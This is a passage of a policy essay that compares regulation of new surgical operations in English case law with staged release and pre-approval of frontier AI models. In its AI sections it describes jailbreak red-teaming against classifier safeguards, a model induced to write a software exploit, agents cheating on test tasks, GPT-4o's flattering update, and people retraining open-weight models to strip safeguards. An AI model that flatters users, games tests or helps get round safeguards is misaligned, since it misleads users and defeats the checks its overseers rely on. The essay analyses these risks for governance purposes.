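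Kerr's record of 1,000 patients without serious harm was also weaker evidence than it seemed. By the rule of 3/*n*, it is compatible with a true serious-harm rate of about one in 330.

According to the headnote in Medical Law Reports' *Hepworth v Kerr* (1995), the court also had to consider whether anyone could have foreseen this particular spinal cord injury. This question matters for any new treatment, because its worst complication may be one that nobody has seen yet. Hepworth won, so the rarity of the injury evidently did not protect Kerr from liability.

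The judge in *Mills v Oxford University Hospitals* (2019) took a more favourable view of a new technique. In 2012 a neurosurgeon removed part of Adrian Mills's brain tumour through a smaller opening than usual, using an endoscope (a thin camera). Mills had a catastrophic bleed and a stroke. The judge held that choosing this technique was not negligent, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Charlotte Jones succeeds in a claim for failure to discuss alternative surgical technique* (2019), an account from the winning barrister's chambers. Mills still won because surgeons also have a duty to tell patients about reasonable alternatives, and his surgeon had not discussed the conventional operation with him. He would have chosen that operation, and the bleed would not have happened.

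Novelty alone therefore did not decide either case. Kerr lost largely because he took a serious risk for a small benefit and did little to control it.

### NICE guidance in court

In *Price v Cwm Taf University Health Board* (2019), a patient had keyhole procedures on a knee and later a partial knee replacement, with a poor result. He argued that the second keyhole procedure went against a NICE guideline. Mr Justice Birss held that departing from the guideline was not prima facie evidence of negligence, so it did not by itself create a case for the doctor to answer. But he thought a departure was "likely to call for an explanation of some sort". The patient lost, as Gatehouse Chambers' *Charles Bagot QC succeeds in important appeal for NHS Wales* (2019) reports. Deka Chambers' *All things NICE* (2023) adds that the explanation a doctor needs depends partly on how strongly the guideline recommends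 one course.

Guidelines can also contradict themselves, as the NICE guidelines did in *Sanderson v Guy's and St Thomas'* (2020), a case about monitoring a baby's heartbeat during labour. According to Hempsons' *Sanderson v Guy’s and St Thomas’ NHS Foundation Trust*, the court ruled that clinicians have to interpret guidelines and apply them with their own judgment, and found that the clinician had acted reasonably.

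*Price* and *Sanderson* concerned clinical guidelines, which recommend how to treat a condition. Interventional procedures guidance is different because much of it is about safeguards, such as recording results. A surgeon may well have a good reason to treat an unusual patient differently from most, but it is harder to think of one for not recording what happened.

### A second attempt at the transanal operation

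A judge considered this kind of guidance in detail in *Snow v Royal United Hospitals Bath* (2023). Malcolm Snow, a 56-year-old engineer, had rectal cancer, which surgeons removed by the transanal route in December 2015. The operation took between eight and a half and nine hours and left him with urinary incontinence and permanent impotence.

NICE had issued guidance on the operation that March, allowing it only under special arrangements. Surgeons were to inform the hospital's governance leads, document why they had selected each patient and enter every case in a registry. The hospital's own process for introducing new procedures dated from 2014. That year, the Royal College of Surgeons of England also called for training, mentoring and assessment when surgeons take up a new technique.

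The judgment in *Malcolm Richard Snow v Royal United Hospitals Bath NHS Foundation Trust* (Roberts, 2023) describes how little of this happened. The two surgeons had attended a course and practised on dead bodies. Snow was their second transanal patient, and they had no mentor or supervisor. Nobody had recorded why they chose this operation for him. The trust's barrister told the court that the governance documents had been lost, which Judge Roberts found implausible.

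One of the surgeons regarded the transanal technique as an extension of the keyhole operation he already knew. It is often hard to say when a changed operation counts as new, but here the judge had NICE's guidance to settle the question. The judge also rejected the barrister's suggestion that the missing records were a matter of form-filling.

The trust had admitted before the trial that it had not told Snow about some important risks. Judge Roberts also found the trust negligent for not providing a mentor or supervision. He quoted *Price* and found no adequate explanation for the departures from NICE's guidance. The surgeon's dismissive attitude to the guidance made the judge less willing to believe the rest of his evidence.

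Snow still had to prove causation. The judge accepted that Snow would have chosen the standard keyhole operation if properly informed. Not every patient can show this. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Watts v North Bristol NHS Trust* (2023) notes that, in a case about spinal surgery, the court was less ready to accept that the patient would have chosen differently.

The judge then had to decide whether the standard operation would have spared Snow. The nerves that control the bladder and sexual function lie just outside the layer of tissue in which the surgeon should cut. Damage to several of them suggested that the surgeons had cut outside that layer more than once, a known hazard for beginners. Snow's urology expert cited studies in which roughly 60% to 85% of men remained potent after the standard operation if surgeons took care to preserve the nerves.

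The trust replied that the two operations have similar results. Judge Roberts thought this was true only for surgeons equally experienced in both, and one of Snow's surgeons had done hundreds of standard operations but only one transanal operation. The trust also argued that Snow's pelvis was too narrow for the standard operation, but radiologists for both sides measured it and agreed that it was not narrow. Snow won. His barrister's summary, *Snow v Royal United Hospitals Bath NHS Trust* (Ellis, 2023), attributes the nerve injuries to failures of governance, consent and technique.

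The decision does not make NICE's guidance binding. The trust had already admitted a breach, its record-keeping was unusually bad, and other High Court judges don't have to follow the ruling. Some of the reasoning also relies on hindsight. The judge thought later events had vindicated NICE, which restricted the operation to research in December 2021, but courts must judge surgeons by what people knew at the time. His finding on supervision is more secure, because the College's advice dated from 2014.

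Litigation was a very slow way to stop a risky operation. The court ruled seven years after Snow's surgery and more than a year after NICE had restricted the operation.

### Ignoring a restriction, or acting without guidance

A surgeon who did Snow's operation in England today, outside any study, would need a strong explanation, because NICE has looked at the evidence and found potential for major safety concerns. If the patient had no other reasonable option and no study was recruiting, that might justify one operation, but hardly doing it routinely. The surgeon could still call as witnesses other experts who use the technique, but a judge would want to know how those experts had dealt with NICE's concerns.

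If NICE has issued no guidance on a procedure, that does not count for or against the surgeon, because NICE may not have heard of the procedure or may have found too little evidence to assess. The court has to apply the sort of reasoning used in *Hepworth* and *Sullivan*, and ask whether the surgeon had a good reason to try the procedure, suitable training and a plan for complications.

A surgeon who performs a new procedure without notifying NICE or applying to the hospital's committee may have broken a rule. This is weaker evidence of negligence than ignoring a restriction, because nobody had yet warned that the procedure might be unsafe. The evidence is stronger if the committee would have spotted an obvious danger.

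### A hospital's own rules

The best-known decision on hospital rules is an American case, *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). A young man broke his leg playing college football, and a doctor at the hospital put it in a plaster cast. His toes became swollen, dark and cold, but the hospital did not bring in a specialist, and he eventually lost the leg below the knee. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the hospital. It allowed the jury to consider the hospital's bylaws, state regulations and national accreditation standards as evidence of what the hospital should have done, though none of these documents settled the standard of care by itself.

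*Darling* also helped to establish that an American hospital has duties of its own to patients. One is to take care in deciding who may operate. In *Johnson v. Misericordia Community Hospital* (1981), Wisconsin's Supreme Court held a hospital liable for letting a surgeon do orthopaedic operations without properly checking his application. A check would have shown that other hospitals had refused or restricted his privileges. A hospital can only judge a surgeon's fitness if it knows what the procedure demands, which is why the court in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* held that robot makers must warn hospitals as well as surgeons.

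This duty matters especially in the United States, where many surgeons are not hospital employees. An NHS trust is normally liable for the negligence of the surgeons it employs, so a patient may not need to prove that the trust was also wrong to give them permission. But *Snow* shows that an English court may also find fault with how the trust prepared its surgeons.

There is a good case for treating a hospital's breach of its own policy as evidence of negligence. The hospital wrote the rule, presumably to make patients safer, so it can hardly complain that the rule was impractical. Patients, who know little about how hospitals introduce new operations, would have a specific rule to cite. Hospitals would also have a reason to follow their policies.

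One objection to using a hospital's own policy as evidence against it is that this may punish careful hospitals. Suppose two hospitals each let surgeons do a new operation alone after five supervised cases. The first has a written policy requiring ten, and the second has no policy. A patient injured in a surgeon's sixth case can cite the policy against the first hospital but has no policy to cite against the second, although both gave the same care. A cautious lawyer might advise the first hospital to lower its number or replace it with something vague like "adequate supervision".

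The objection is reasonable, but it is strongest if courts treat a policy as the legal standard, and neither *Darling* nor *Price* supports treating internal rules or guidance that way. The first hospital could call experts to say that five cases is normal and that its own rule required more than the law does. The second hospital would not be safe, because its patient could rely on national guidance, as Snow did. The Bath trust had a written process for new procedures, and its failure to produce records of following that process hurt its case.

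Hospital rules can also conflict with national advice, as they did in *LXLP v St George's* (2026). Coates-Walker (2026) concludes from the case that lawyers should examine the expert evidence critically instead of expecting guidance to decide the outcome. A hospital that deliberately departs from national guidance would do well to record why.

### A surgeon who bypasses the committee

A patient may not win damages even if the surgeon broke a rule. Suppose a hospital requires its new-procedure committee to approve any operation new to it. A surgeon performs one without applying for approval, and the patient suffers a permanent nerve injury.

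The missing application proves that the surgeon broke the hospital's rule, but to prove breach of the standard of care, the patient has to show what was wrong with the treatment. If the surgeon had done 50 of these operations elsewhere with good results, respected colleagues might well support the decision to operate, and the claim could fail on breach. Suppose instead that the surgeon had attempted the operation only once before and had no supervisor, and the court finds that negligent.

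The patient must then show that the injury would probably not have happened if the surgeon had followed the rules. Say that 5% of patients have a nerve injury after the standard operation, 12% after the new one when an unsupervised beginner does it, and 8% when a proctor is present. The result depends on what the committee would have done:

| If the surgeon had applied, the committee would probably have | The patient would have had | Would this probably have avoided the injury? |
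|---|---|---|
| Refused | The standard operation | Yes: 95% of patients escape it |
| Approved with a proctor | The new operation, supervised | Not on these figures: a proctor prevents 4 of every 12 injuries |
| Approved without conditions | The same operation by the same surgeon | No |

If the committee would have refused to approve the new procedure, the reasoning is close to that in *Snow*. Most patients who have the standard operation do not suffer this injury, so this patient probably would not have either. The hospital could reply that the patient's unusual anatomy made the injury likely with either operation.

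If the committee would have insisted on a proctor, the patient would still, on these figures, have had only a one-in-three chance of avoiding injury. English courts do not normally award a third of the damages for a one-in-three chance, so the patient would get nothing. Better evidence about the operation could change this. If a video showed the surgeon cutting in the wrong place for ten minutes, a judge might well conclude that a proctor would have intervened.

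If the committee would have approved the application as it stood, bypassing it made no difference to the patient. The hospital could point out that the committees Blazeby and colleagues studied approved most procedures without national guidance for standard care. A court would want evidence about the particular committee, but the more lenient that committee usually is, the harder it is for a patient to win damages from a surgeon who bypassed it.

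The same problem affects other safeguards. Failing to enter a patient in a registry can't have caused that patient's injury, because the entry would have come after the operation. The omission may have contributed to later patients' injuries by hiding a pattern, but those patients would find that very hard to prove.

### How much the threat of a claim matters

Some doctors and politicians have worried that the law is too hard on innovators. A British bill would have given doctors a defence if they consulted colleagues before trying a new treatment, but it became law in 2016 without this defence. Keren-Paz and colleagues summarise six seminars held between 2015 and 2017 with doctors, lawyers, insurers and patients' groups. Participants found no reliable evidence that English negligence law stifles innovation, and thought the proposed defence would have exposed patients to irresponsible treatment.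 Supporters of the bill had declined to attend. The legal scholars Hoppe and Miola also argue that *Bolam* and *Bolitho* do not inhibit new treatments.

If the threat of a claim does little to discourage good new operations, it may also do little to discourage bad ones. The seminar participants thought doctors generally feared disciplinary action more than being sued, though the evidence was anecdotal. A hospital that wants surgeons to use its committee can discipline those who don't, without waiting for an injury or proving what caused it.

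A scheme could also compensate patients injured by innovative treatments even if nobody was negligent, an approach many participants in the seminars supported. The patient whose surgeon bypassed the committee would then receive money in all three situations in the table. But the scheme would pay the same for an injury whether or not the surgeon had followed the rules, so hospitals would need another way to enforce them.

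## The case for staging AI development and release

AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a new model is ready, much as surgeons decide when to try a new operation. But a model spreads far faster. Keyhole surgery took about four years to become the usual way to remove a gallbladder in the United States. By contrast, the AI company Anthropic had to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after launch, and the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

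Staged release means giving a new model to a few users first and to more as evidence about its safety comes in. The best argument for it is that a flaw harms fewer people before it is fixed. Suppose a model has a flaw that seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, and the developer needs two weeks to notice and fix it. If 100 million people start using the model at once, about 2,000 are harmed before the fix. If only 500,000 people have it first, about ten are harmed, and everyone else waits two weeks. A first group of 1,000 would be too small, because the flaw would probably harm none of them. By the rule of 3/*n*, about 300,000 users have to go a week unharmed before the developer can be fairly confident that the weekly rate is below one in 100,000.

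A narrow release also keeps later choices open. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

AI developers have the same conflict of interest as the inventor of an operation, since they choose the tests, run them and profit from the release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and that work to prevent harm needs time to catch up with what models can do.

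AI is easier to test than surgery in one way. Every copy of a model is identical, so tests of one copy apply to all of them, whereas no two surgeons perform an operation in quite the same way.

### The IDEAL stages and their AI counterparts

| IDEAL stage | Nearest AI practice | What AI practice lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-IDEAL | Tests before anyone uses the model, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | Agreement on which results should stop a developer |
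| 1. Idea | First use by the developer's own staff | A published account of the first uses, good or bad |
| 2a. Development | Access for a few outside users while the developer is still changing the model and its safeguards | A public log of each change and the reason for it |
| 2b. Exploration | Access for more groups of vetted users | Outcomes that all developers agree to measure |
| 3. Assessment | None before general release | A randomised trial |
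| 4. Long-term study | General release, with monitoring and incident reports | A registry covering every developer's models |

A company's internal use of an AI model is an imperfect match for the first use of a new operation, because the first patient bears most of the operation's risk, whereas a model used internally can put outsiders at risk. It might write insecure code that customers later run, or make mistakes while helping to train the next model.

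The biggest gap in AI development is the lack of comparative trials. Developers do run randomised experiments, such as giving different users different versions of a model, but these measure what users prefer. The nearest thing to a trial of harm is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only the internet. In one that Anthropic reported in 2025, small groups planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, against 25% for those without it. This is useful evidence, but the study tested only written plans, from a few dozen people at most.

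Real harm would be much harder to test in a trial, because the victims of a cyberattack are usually not the people using the model. Giving access to users at random would therefore not create a comparable group of people who are safe from attack. Some benefits would be easier to test. If a developer had more applicants for early access than places, it could choose among them at random, then compare how many security holes the accepted and rejected applicants fixed.

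### DECIDE-AI and clinical AI

Medical researchers have already drawn on IDEAL for AI. In 2022, Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, including Peter McCulloch of the IDEAL group, published DECIDE-AI, the reporting guideline for early studies of AI systems that advise doctors. It covers the first small studies on real patients, roughly IDEAL's stages 1 to 2a. These studies follow tests of the system's accuracy on old records and precede any large trial.

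The checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that would suit any clinical study. The version in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* includes items on who will use the system, on which patients, and how it fits into their care. Researchers also have to report changes to the system during the study, with the timing and reason for each, as surgeons should in stage 2a of IDEAL.

Clinical AI has a stage 3, which general-purpose models lack. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes SPIRIT-AI, a guideline for planning randomised trials of AI, and CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting them. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* combines DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI with an earlier guideline for prediction models in SALIENT, a single route into practice.

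Several groups have since extended the staging to digital technology. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from an American society of keyhole surgeons, cites advice to test a surgical robot's AI separately, then on simulators, and only then in patients. *A life-cycle approach to digital health technology assessment* proposes using the IDEAL stages to assess digital products repeatedly instead of once.

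*From scanner to scalpel* proposes a version of IDEAL for AI, called IDEAL-AI. IDEAL sets a rough number of patients for each stage, but an algorithm may have learned from millions of old scans without ever influencing a live decision. IDEAL-AI therefore assigns a stage by intended use, risk and the variety of sites, among other things. It also distinguishes live use from a "silent" study, in which the system makes predictions on current patients but isn't used in their care.

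Reviewers often use DECIDE-AI to score other people's studies, but they find few to score. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found six eligible studies among 5,987 citations. The guideline can make an early study more informative, but like IDEAL, it cannot require anyone to conduct one.

### GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release with a general-purpose model, GPT-2, in 2019. It announced the model, which wrote unusually convincing text, in February, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

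The delay produced some evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, the next largest 6.72 and a medium one 6.07, so the full version was only slightly more credible than the next largest. OpenAI also said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. But it had not decided in advance what evidence would justify each release. By August, two researchers had published their own copy of the full model.

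Each stage of GPT-2's release also involved a different model. The safety record of a small version can't show what people will do with a more capable one, just as good results with one operation don't prove that the next is safe. Developers learn more by keeping the model the same and widening the group of users.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic did something closer to this in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) describes how the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could fix such flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists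 Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco among the partners.

Anthropic made general release conditional on safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of the model's hacking abilities. When it expanded the programme, it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built such safeguards.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the first announcement, Anthropic judged that it had met the condition and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request, and an older, weaker model answers any that seem to concern hacking, biology or chemistry, or copying the model's abilities. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing's partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards.

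The evidence for release came largely from red-teaming. A universal jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. If those hours are typical, the rate of discovery could still be as high as about three per 1,000 hours, by the rule of 3/*n*. Attackers spending a total of 10,000 hours might then find as many as 30, and they could share each one. Anthropic did not claim that its safeguards were unbreakable, and it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks that got through.

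This was an unusual kind of stage-gating. The narrow release gave defenders a head start, but the tests that justified the wide release took place mostly outside it. Anthropic also set the condition for wide release and decided when it had been met, without publishing a threshold that an outsider could check. Its position was much like that of a surgeon who invents an operation and then declares it ready for general use.

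The US government halted the release on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. The government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

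Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, which suggests that the halt prevented little harm. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though other people could repeat the test. It trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users had access again the next day.

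Someone outside the company could therefore stop a frontier model quickly, which no regulator could have done with keyhole gallbladder surgery. But nobody had said beforehand what would trigger a halt or what evidence would end it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted that such approval had no set process. Anthropic objected to this halt, though it supported a legal power to block unsafe releases.

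Anthropic has continued to give different users different access. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that when the company updated both models in September, it again kept the Mythos version for vetted partners. In October it added three levels of access for security professionals, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). NICE's 2012 rules for heart valves similarly gave different groups of patients access on different conditions.

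### An FDA for AI?

Some proposals would give these decisions to a regulator. In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended regulating the most capable models the way the FDA regulates its riskiest class of medical devices. Developers would have to pass approval gates and prove to the regulator that a model was safe enough. The regulator would have access to the evidence, and industry fees would help pay for its work.

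Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, is more cautious. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a minimum of required experiments combined with a government licence. They think simply copying this approach would suit frontier models poorly, partly because the product and the harms to test for are hard to define. They recommend first improving the tests and learning from other kinds of AI regulation.

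Both proposals make sense if approval doesn't require the kind of randomised trial a drug regulator can demand, since nobody knows how to run the equivalent for a frontier model. A regulator could still require specified tests, then a limited release with compulsory reporting. Medicare combined restricted use with reporting in this way when it paid for heart valves only at hospitals that reported every case.

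Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation along these lines. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, internal use or training.
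- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help to improve later ones.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The plan adds a checkpoint before internal use, similar to the hospital committee in surgery. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, which is long enough to find an obvious fault but probably not a subtle one.

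After Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei partly answers this in his November outline, where he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

### Limits on capability

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also call for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

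*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggests perplexity as a measure for such a limit. Perplexity comes from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It equals e^*L*, where *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts, so lower perplexity is better. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between about seven equally likely next pieces of text.

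Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

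| Models | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss has three problems. First, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Second, a developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Third, companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

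These are good objections to using loss alone. Loss, like operating time in studies of surgeons' learning curves, is easy to measure but isn't the outcome that matters. Kaplan would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Those measures reflect the danger more directly but are harder to standardise between companies.

### What the law requires before release

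Two laws already cover frontier models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations | A model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million |
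| What the developer must do | Notify the Commission, test the model (including by red-teaming), and assess and reduce the risks | Publish a report on the model by the time of release; larger developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a safety framework |
| How the law limits exposure until then | No staged limits | No staged limits |
| Who has power to stop | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Nobody under this law; the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

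Neither SB 53 nor the EU's law requires permission before release. SB 53 mainly makes developers publish what they have done, which is useful in the way a surgeon's published case series is. The EU's law is stronger because it requires testing and gives a regulator power to act on the results.

Thresholds based on computing power may also miss capable models. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. SB 53's reporting duties might not apply to them.

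### When a changed model needs a new review

Developers update models every few months, so any gate needs a rule about which updates have to pass through it again. The FDA has one for medical devices that contain AI. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

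Suppose a program detects skin cancer in photographs. The plan might let the maker retrain it on photographs from a new camera, as long as its accuracy on a fixed set of images stayed above a stated level. Using the program to recommend treatment would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

This would suit many updates to a frontier model's safeguards, such as the classifier Anthropic added in June. It suits a newly trained model less well, because the developer may not know what the model can do. For example, Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models to predict how a genetic change affects the way a virus's shell assembles, yet they predicted this better than specialised models.

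SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model but doesn't define the phrase. Larger developers have to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. They judge their own changes, like a surgeon deciding whether his change to a procedure is big enough to need committee review, but they have to publish their criterion.

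Under the European Commission's guidelines, anyone who modifies someone else's AI model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold is easy to check, but retraining that falls far below it can remove a model's safeguards.

Behaviour would be a better trigger for review. If an AI agent cheated in 4% of runs on a fixed set of test tasks and the next version cheated in 8%, that would be a reason to review the new version, even if the update took very little computing power.

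Developers can repeat such tests more easily than surgeons can repeat a study. A developer needs about 550 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. A surgeon who does 50 operations a year would need 11 years to collect as many cases of one technique. A regulator could therefore require the same tests on every version and a full review if any result worsened by more than a set amount.

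As with operations, a new AI model should be compared with the last version that outsiders fully reviewed, so that gradual drift shows up. The tests should also cover the safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a regulator who examined only that model would find no difference between the public version and the one Anthropic restricts.

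## Where the comparison with surgery breaks down

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration might require developers to prove AI models safe before release, as drug companies must. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, argues that the comparison is "fundamentally misplaced" because AI models are information products, closer to software or speech than to drugs. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues instead that the United States should vet the most powerful AI models before they reach the public, as it does medicines, cars and nuclear technology. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning computer scientist, also wants an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reports in *He Helped Create Modern AI*.

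*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) warns against extending the comparison between AI and drugs "uncritically", because a drug has a stable composition and an AI system may change with every update. This common objection doesn't apply to surgery, because operations keep changing too. But surgery differs from AI in other ways that matter more.

### A million failures after a clean test

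Suppose a developer tests a model 3,000 times and it never fails. By the rule of 3/*n*, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If people then use the model a billion times, it could fail a million times. A surgeon who does 50 operations a year would need 60 years to reach 3,000, and a complication rate of 0.1% would harm one of that surgeon's patients every 20 years.

Popular models reach a billion uses quickly. According to OpenAI figures reported by Gizmodo, ChatGPT was handling about 18 billion messages a week in late 2025, which is a billion in under ten hours. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which is about 560,000 people. ChatGPT may not have caused their distress, but an update that handled such conversations badly could affect many of them before anyone noticed.

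A new operation spreads only as fast as surgeons learn it, and different surgeons make different mistakes. But every copy of an AI model has the same faults, and products that other companies build on it may have them too. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that a flaw in one widely used model can make many products fail together.

But developers can run far more tests than surgeons can. Three million tests without a failure would lower the highest plausible failure rate to one in a million, or 1,000 failures in a billion uses. Running that many tests is feasible for short answers but much harder for an AI agent that spends a day on each task.

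Developers can also learn more from each test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculated how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful answer, instead of only checking whether it had produced one. The highest probability in a batch of prompts rose predictably as the batch grew. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst of 10,000 would have about a 1-in-460 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about a 1-in-60 chance.

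When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The closest equivalent in surgery is de Leval's count of near misses, which would have revealed trouble earlier than the deaths did. But the forecasts are based on the assumption that later prompts will resemble the test prompts, and people keep finding new uses for a model.

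### One model, many uses

A surgeon operates to treat a particular condition and can usually name the outcome that matters, such as whether the cancer returns. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so no single success rate. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* points out that drug regulators mostly know where to look for harm. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and there are standard ways to measure the damage. With frontier AI, nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Red-teaming tends to cover only what testers have thought of, just as banks' stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

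One solution is to evaluate the underlying model and its products separately. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) first examines the model's general abilities and safety, then tests each product for its particular use. The product evaluation can end with a silent trial, a clinical pilot or a staged rollout. NICE does something similar when it issues separate guidance on the same procedure for two conditions.

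Surgery already has a general-purpose product, the da Vinci robot, and most of its uses went unreviewed. A product's generality is therefore a reason to review its important uses separately rather than to give up on review.

This works when a hospital or bank adopts a model for a stated purpose, but less well for a chatbot, because users decide what to do with it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the company had been slow to recognise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Surgeons call this kind of spread to new uses indication creep, but they know what each operation is for.

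### Taking a model back

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollout finished the next day, and the fault was clear by 27 April. On 28 April OpenAI began a return to the previous version that took about 24 hours. By contrast, surgeons in Norway took months to stop transanal surgery after they first noticed the recurrences.

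The episode also shows how a small release can mislead. OpenAI first tried the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. Adding more users to the trial would not have helped, because it measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases people.

Developers can withdraw a model only while they control it. Some publish a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run a copy. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast the GPT-4o update with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights and more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b but could not recall the copies already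 downloaded. A published operation is similar, because surgeons would still know how to perform it. But surgeons need a hospital to operate in, and Norway had only seven hospitals to persuade.

The developer of an open-weight model has to complete all the stages before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers first give partial access to a model they still control, and watch for unexpected uses. Tse and colleagues recommend a wider margin of safety, because users can remove the safeguards once they have the weights. People have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, so good behaviour during a hosted trial is weak evidence of how a retrained copy will behave. The developer would have to test retrained versions as well.

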